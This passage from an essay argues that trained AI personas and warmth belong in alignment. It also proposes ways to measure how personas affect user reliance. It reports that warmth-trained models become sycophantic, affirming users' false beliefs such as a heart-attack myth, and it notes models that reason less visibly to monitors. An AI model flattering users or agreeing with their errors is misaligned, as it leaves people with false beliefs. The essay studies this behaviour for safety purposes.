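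Another objection is that personas are ordinary product design. Companies have long used attractive packaging and friendly staff, and people don't consider these alignment problems. On this view, designers and consumer lawyers can handle any problems with Maya's smile.

That argument is fair for faces but not for trained character. Changing a model's face doesn't make it less accurate, whereas warmth training did. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) describes warmth as a small "cosmetic" change that can seriously harm users' safety. Its example is the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, which most models call a hoax but a warm one may treat as an interesting idea.

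Critics can also argue that if "alignment" covers every design choice that affects belief, the word becomes too broad to help anyone decide what to work on. The crown logo made users of GOV.UK Chat see it as trustworthy, so logos would count, and typefaces and loading speeds might too. They would then fall in the same category as a model that deceives its developers.

A narrower rule would avoid some of this by counting a persona choice only if it makes the model less accurate or makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A logo could count only if someone showed that it had one of these effects. The critic can answer that alignment would then depend on the audience, because the same model might be aligned when speaking to adults and misaligned when speaking to children. That is less of a problem if alignment describes the whole product people use rather than the model alone.

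Trained character belongs in alignment, because it can change a model's answers and the same training methods produce both the character and the answers. Faces, voices and on-screen names fit better under product safety, where a team can test them with the intended users. Requiring that test before the product goes on sale matters more than which label is used.

The remaining objection is that distrusting an accurate system also does harm. In Berger's datasets, people got about 14 in every 100 decisions wrong by rejecting correct AI advice. The problem grows as systems improve. If a system is right 99% of the time, the invented acceptance rates from the avatar example imply about 20 mistakes per 100 decisions for users of plain text and about 12 for users of the avatar. The avatar would do net harm only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 53 times as bad as rejecting a right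 one.

However, those rates may change as systems improve. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a more capable system's errors are harder to detect because its answers are more convincing. If people accepted nearly all the remaining errors in any format, a face could add little to the harm and a warning would do little to reduce it.

The harm from distrust is a good reason not to assume that personas are bad, but it isn't a reason to exclude them from alignment. If a system gives a shopper the right deadline in a way that makes her reject it, it has also failed to leave her with an accurate belief. A developer who accepted this would look for the persona that best helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which might be neither the most charming nor the plainest.

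### What developers do

In its system card for GPT-4o, a safety report published in August 2024, OpenAI warned that a human-like voice could make users trust false answers even more. It also noted that some testers had spoken to the model in ways that suggested attachment.

OpenAI nevertheless chose a friendly default. In February 2025, *sharing the latest model spec* described the model's standard conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and explained how users and developers could adapt it. Its guidance on appropriate style covered voice conversations, bullet points and code, and aimed to make answers clear and usable.

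OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style, which should now adapt to what people prefer. It kept a stronger default that the model should approach questions objectively. Users can ask the model to take a side, but it shouldn't take one just to please them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that criticism of flattery by chatbots has grown.

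This policy assumes that a model's style can change while the facts stay the same, and the warmth experiments are a reason to check that. A model that adapts to a user's preference for a warm, reassuring manner might also become more likely to agree with the user's mistakes. The risk may be modest, because adapting to one user doesn't require retraining, and system prompts had weaker effects than training did. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so they may not always follow its rule about objectivity.

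Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that some of the material OpenAI removed or reduced was about character rather than style, such as the instructions to be kind, to be curious and to love humanity. The warmth experiments support the broader point that manner and substance are hard to separate. But they don't show that a model told to love humanity would behave better, and they give some reason to worry that it might flatter people.

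Anthropic treats trained character as part of alignment. Its alignment team's web page, *Alignment*, lists developing the "ideal persona" for Claude as part of the team's work, alongside keeping models helpful, honest and harmless. This persona is the character that shows in Claude's words and actions. A company that builds Maya on Claude still chooses her face, her voice and much of her manner.

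Training a character doesn't always work as intended. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a note from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The warmth experiments had nearly the opposite problem, since training on tone also changed the facts the models gave. Together, these results suggest that developers can't easily predict how far a trait will spread. A model that is careful about uncertainty in ordinary chats may be less careful when it plays Maya, so a company needs to test the persona it plans to use.

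Developers test whether models follow their rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Spec, which then included defaults on honesty, factuality, personality and style. Such tests can catch a model that flatters users or states guesses as facts. System cards also cover how well researchers can monitor a model. Lindsey cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and a similar report by OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

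Neither kind of test measures whether people accept wrong answers more often from one voice or persona than from another. A model could follow every honesty rule in its text and still mislead more people when a synthetic voice reads that text aloud. A developer has to test people as well as the model to detect this effect.

### Measuring persona before release

Researchers already have an automatic way to measure how warm a reply sounds. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used a score called SocioT Warmth, which relies on GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how likely a piece of text is in different settings. In simplified form:

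warmth = log P(reply after "My friend said") − log P(reply after "The stranger said")

P is the probability GPT-2 gives to the reply. The score is positive if the reply sounds more like a friend's than a stranger's, and negative if the reverse is true. The full version also compares lovers, mentors and idols with enemies, examiners and dictators. A developer can score thousands of replies this way for little money, but the score can't measure whether the replies are true, whether people believe them, or how a voice sounds.

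A developer can also automate part of the accuracy test. The warmth researchers asked each question in 18 versions, with one of eight personal contexts or none, and with or without a false belief. A company could ask its model the same questions with and without Maya's system prompt and count the errors. Standard benchmarks aren't enough, because most of the warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics but made more errors in open conversation.

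Measuring what people do is harder. One established measure is the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people abandon their own answer for the AI's. Another is the weight of advice, which works for numbers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a shopper guesses that she has 20 days to return the kettle, Maya tells her 30, and she settles on 28, the weight is 0.8. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Both measures need a first answer, so they work poorly for long conversations, in which the AI may influence how people see the question before they answer.

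Ibrahim and colleagues suggest in their paper on overreliance that developers could plant errors in controlled studies and record how often people check answers, open sources or ask follow-up questions. Developers could also track people's reliance from turn to turn in a conversation, or compare a user's draft with the final text to see how much came from the AI.

The most useful proposal for personas is a calibration curve, which plots how often people accept answers against how often those answers are right. Suppose a model is right more often about kettles than about tenancy law. A persona that made people accept more of its answers about tenancy law, but not about kettles, would flatten the curve. Similarly, the cartoon in the invented trust ratings narrowed the gap between the accurate and inaccurate systems.

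For questions without a clear right answer, the overreliance paper suggests counting people as having relied too much if they used the AI and didn't get the outcome they wanted. This lets researchers study advice about careers or relationships, but it doesn't separate bad judgement from bad luck. Someone who sensibly follows advice that works 95% of the time would still count as relying too much the other 5% of the time. Randomly assigning users to one of two personas and comparing the groups would help, because luck should affect both about equally.

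The same paper responds to the complaint that there is little evidence of harm from overreliance, arguing that this is partly because nobody has had good ways to measure it. It also examines 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, using three language models to identify cases where people relied on AI without enough checking. Such cases have made up a sustained share of the reports over the past decade. But people report harm only when they notice it, and these counts don't show whether a face or a voice contributed.

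Before release, a developer could run the same kind of test as a public agency, giving people right and wrong answers in each voice and persona it plans to offer. Testing people takes longer than running an automatic benchmark, so companies that release models every few weeks may want to reuse old results. They could measure the new model's error rate and assume that people accept its errors as often as before. That assumption fails if the new model's errors are more convincing, so at least some of the wrong answers in the test should come from the new model.
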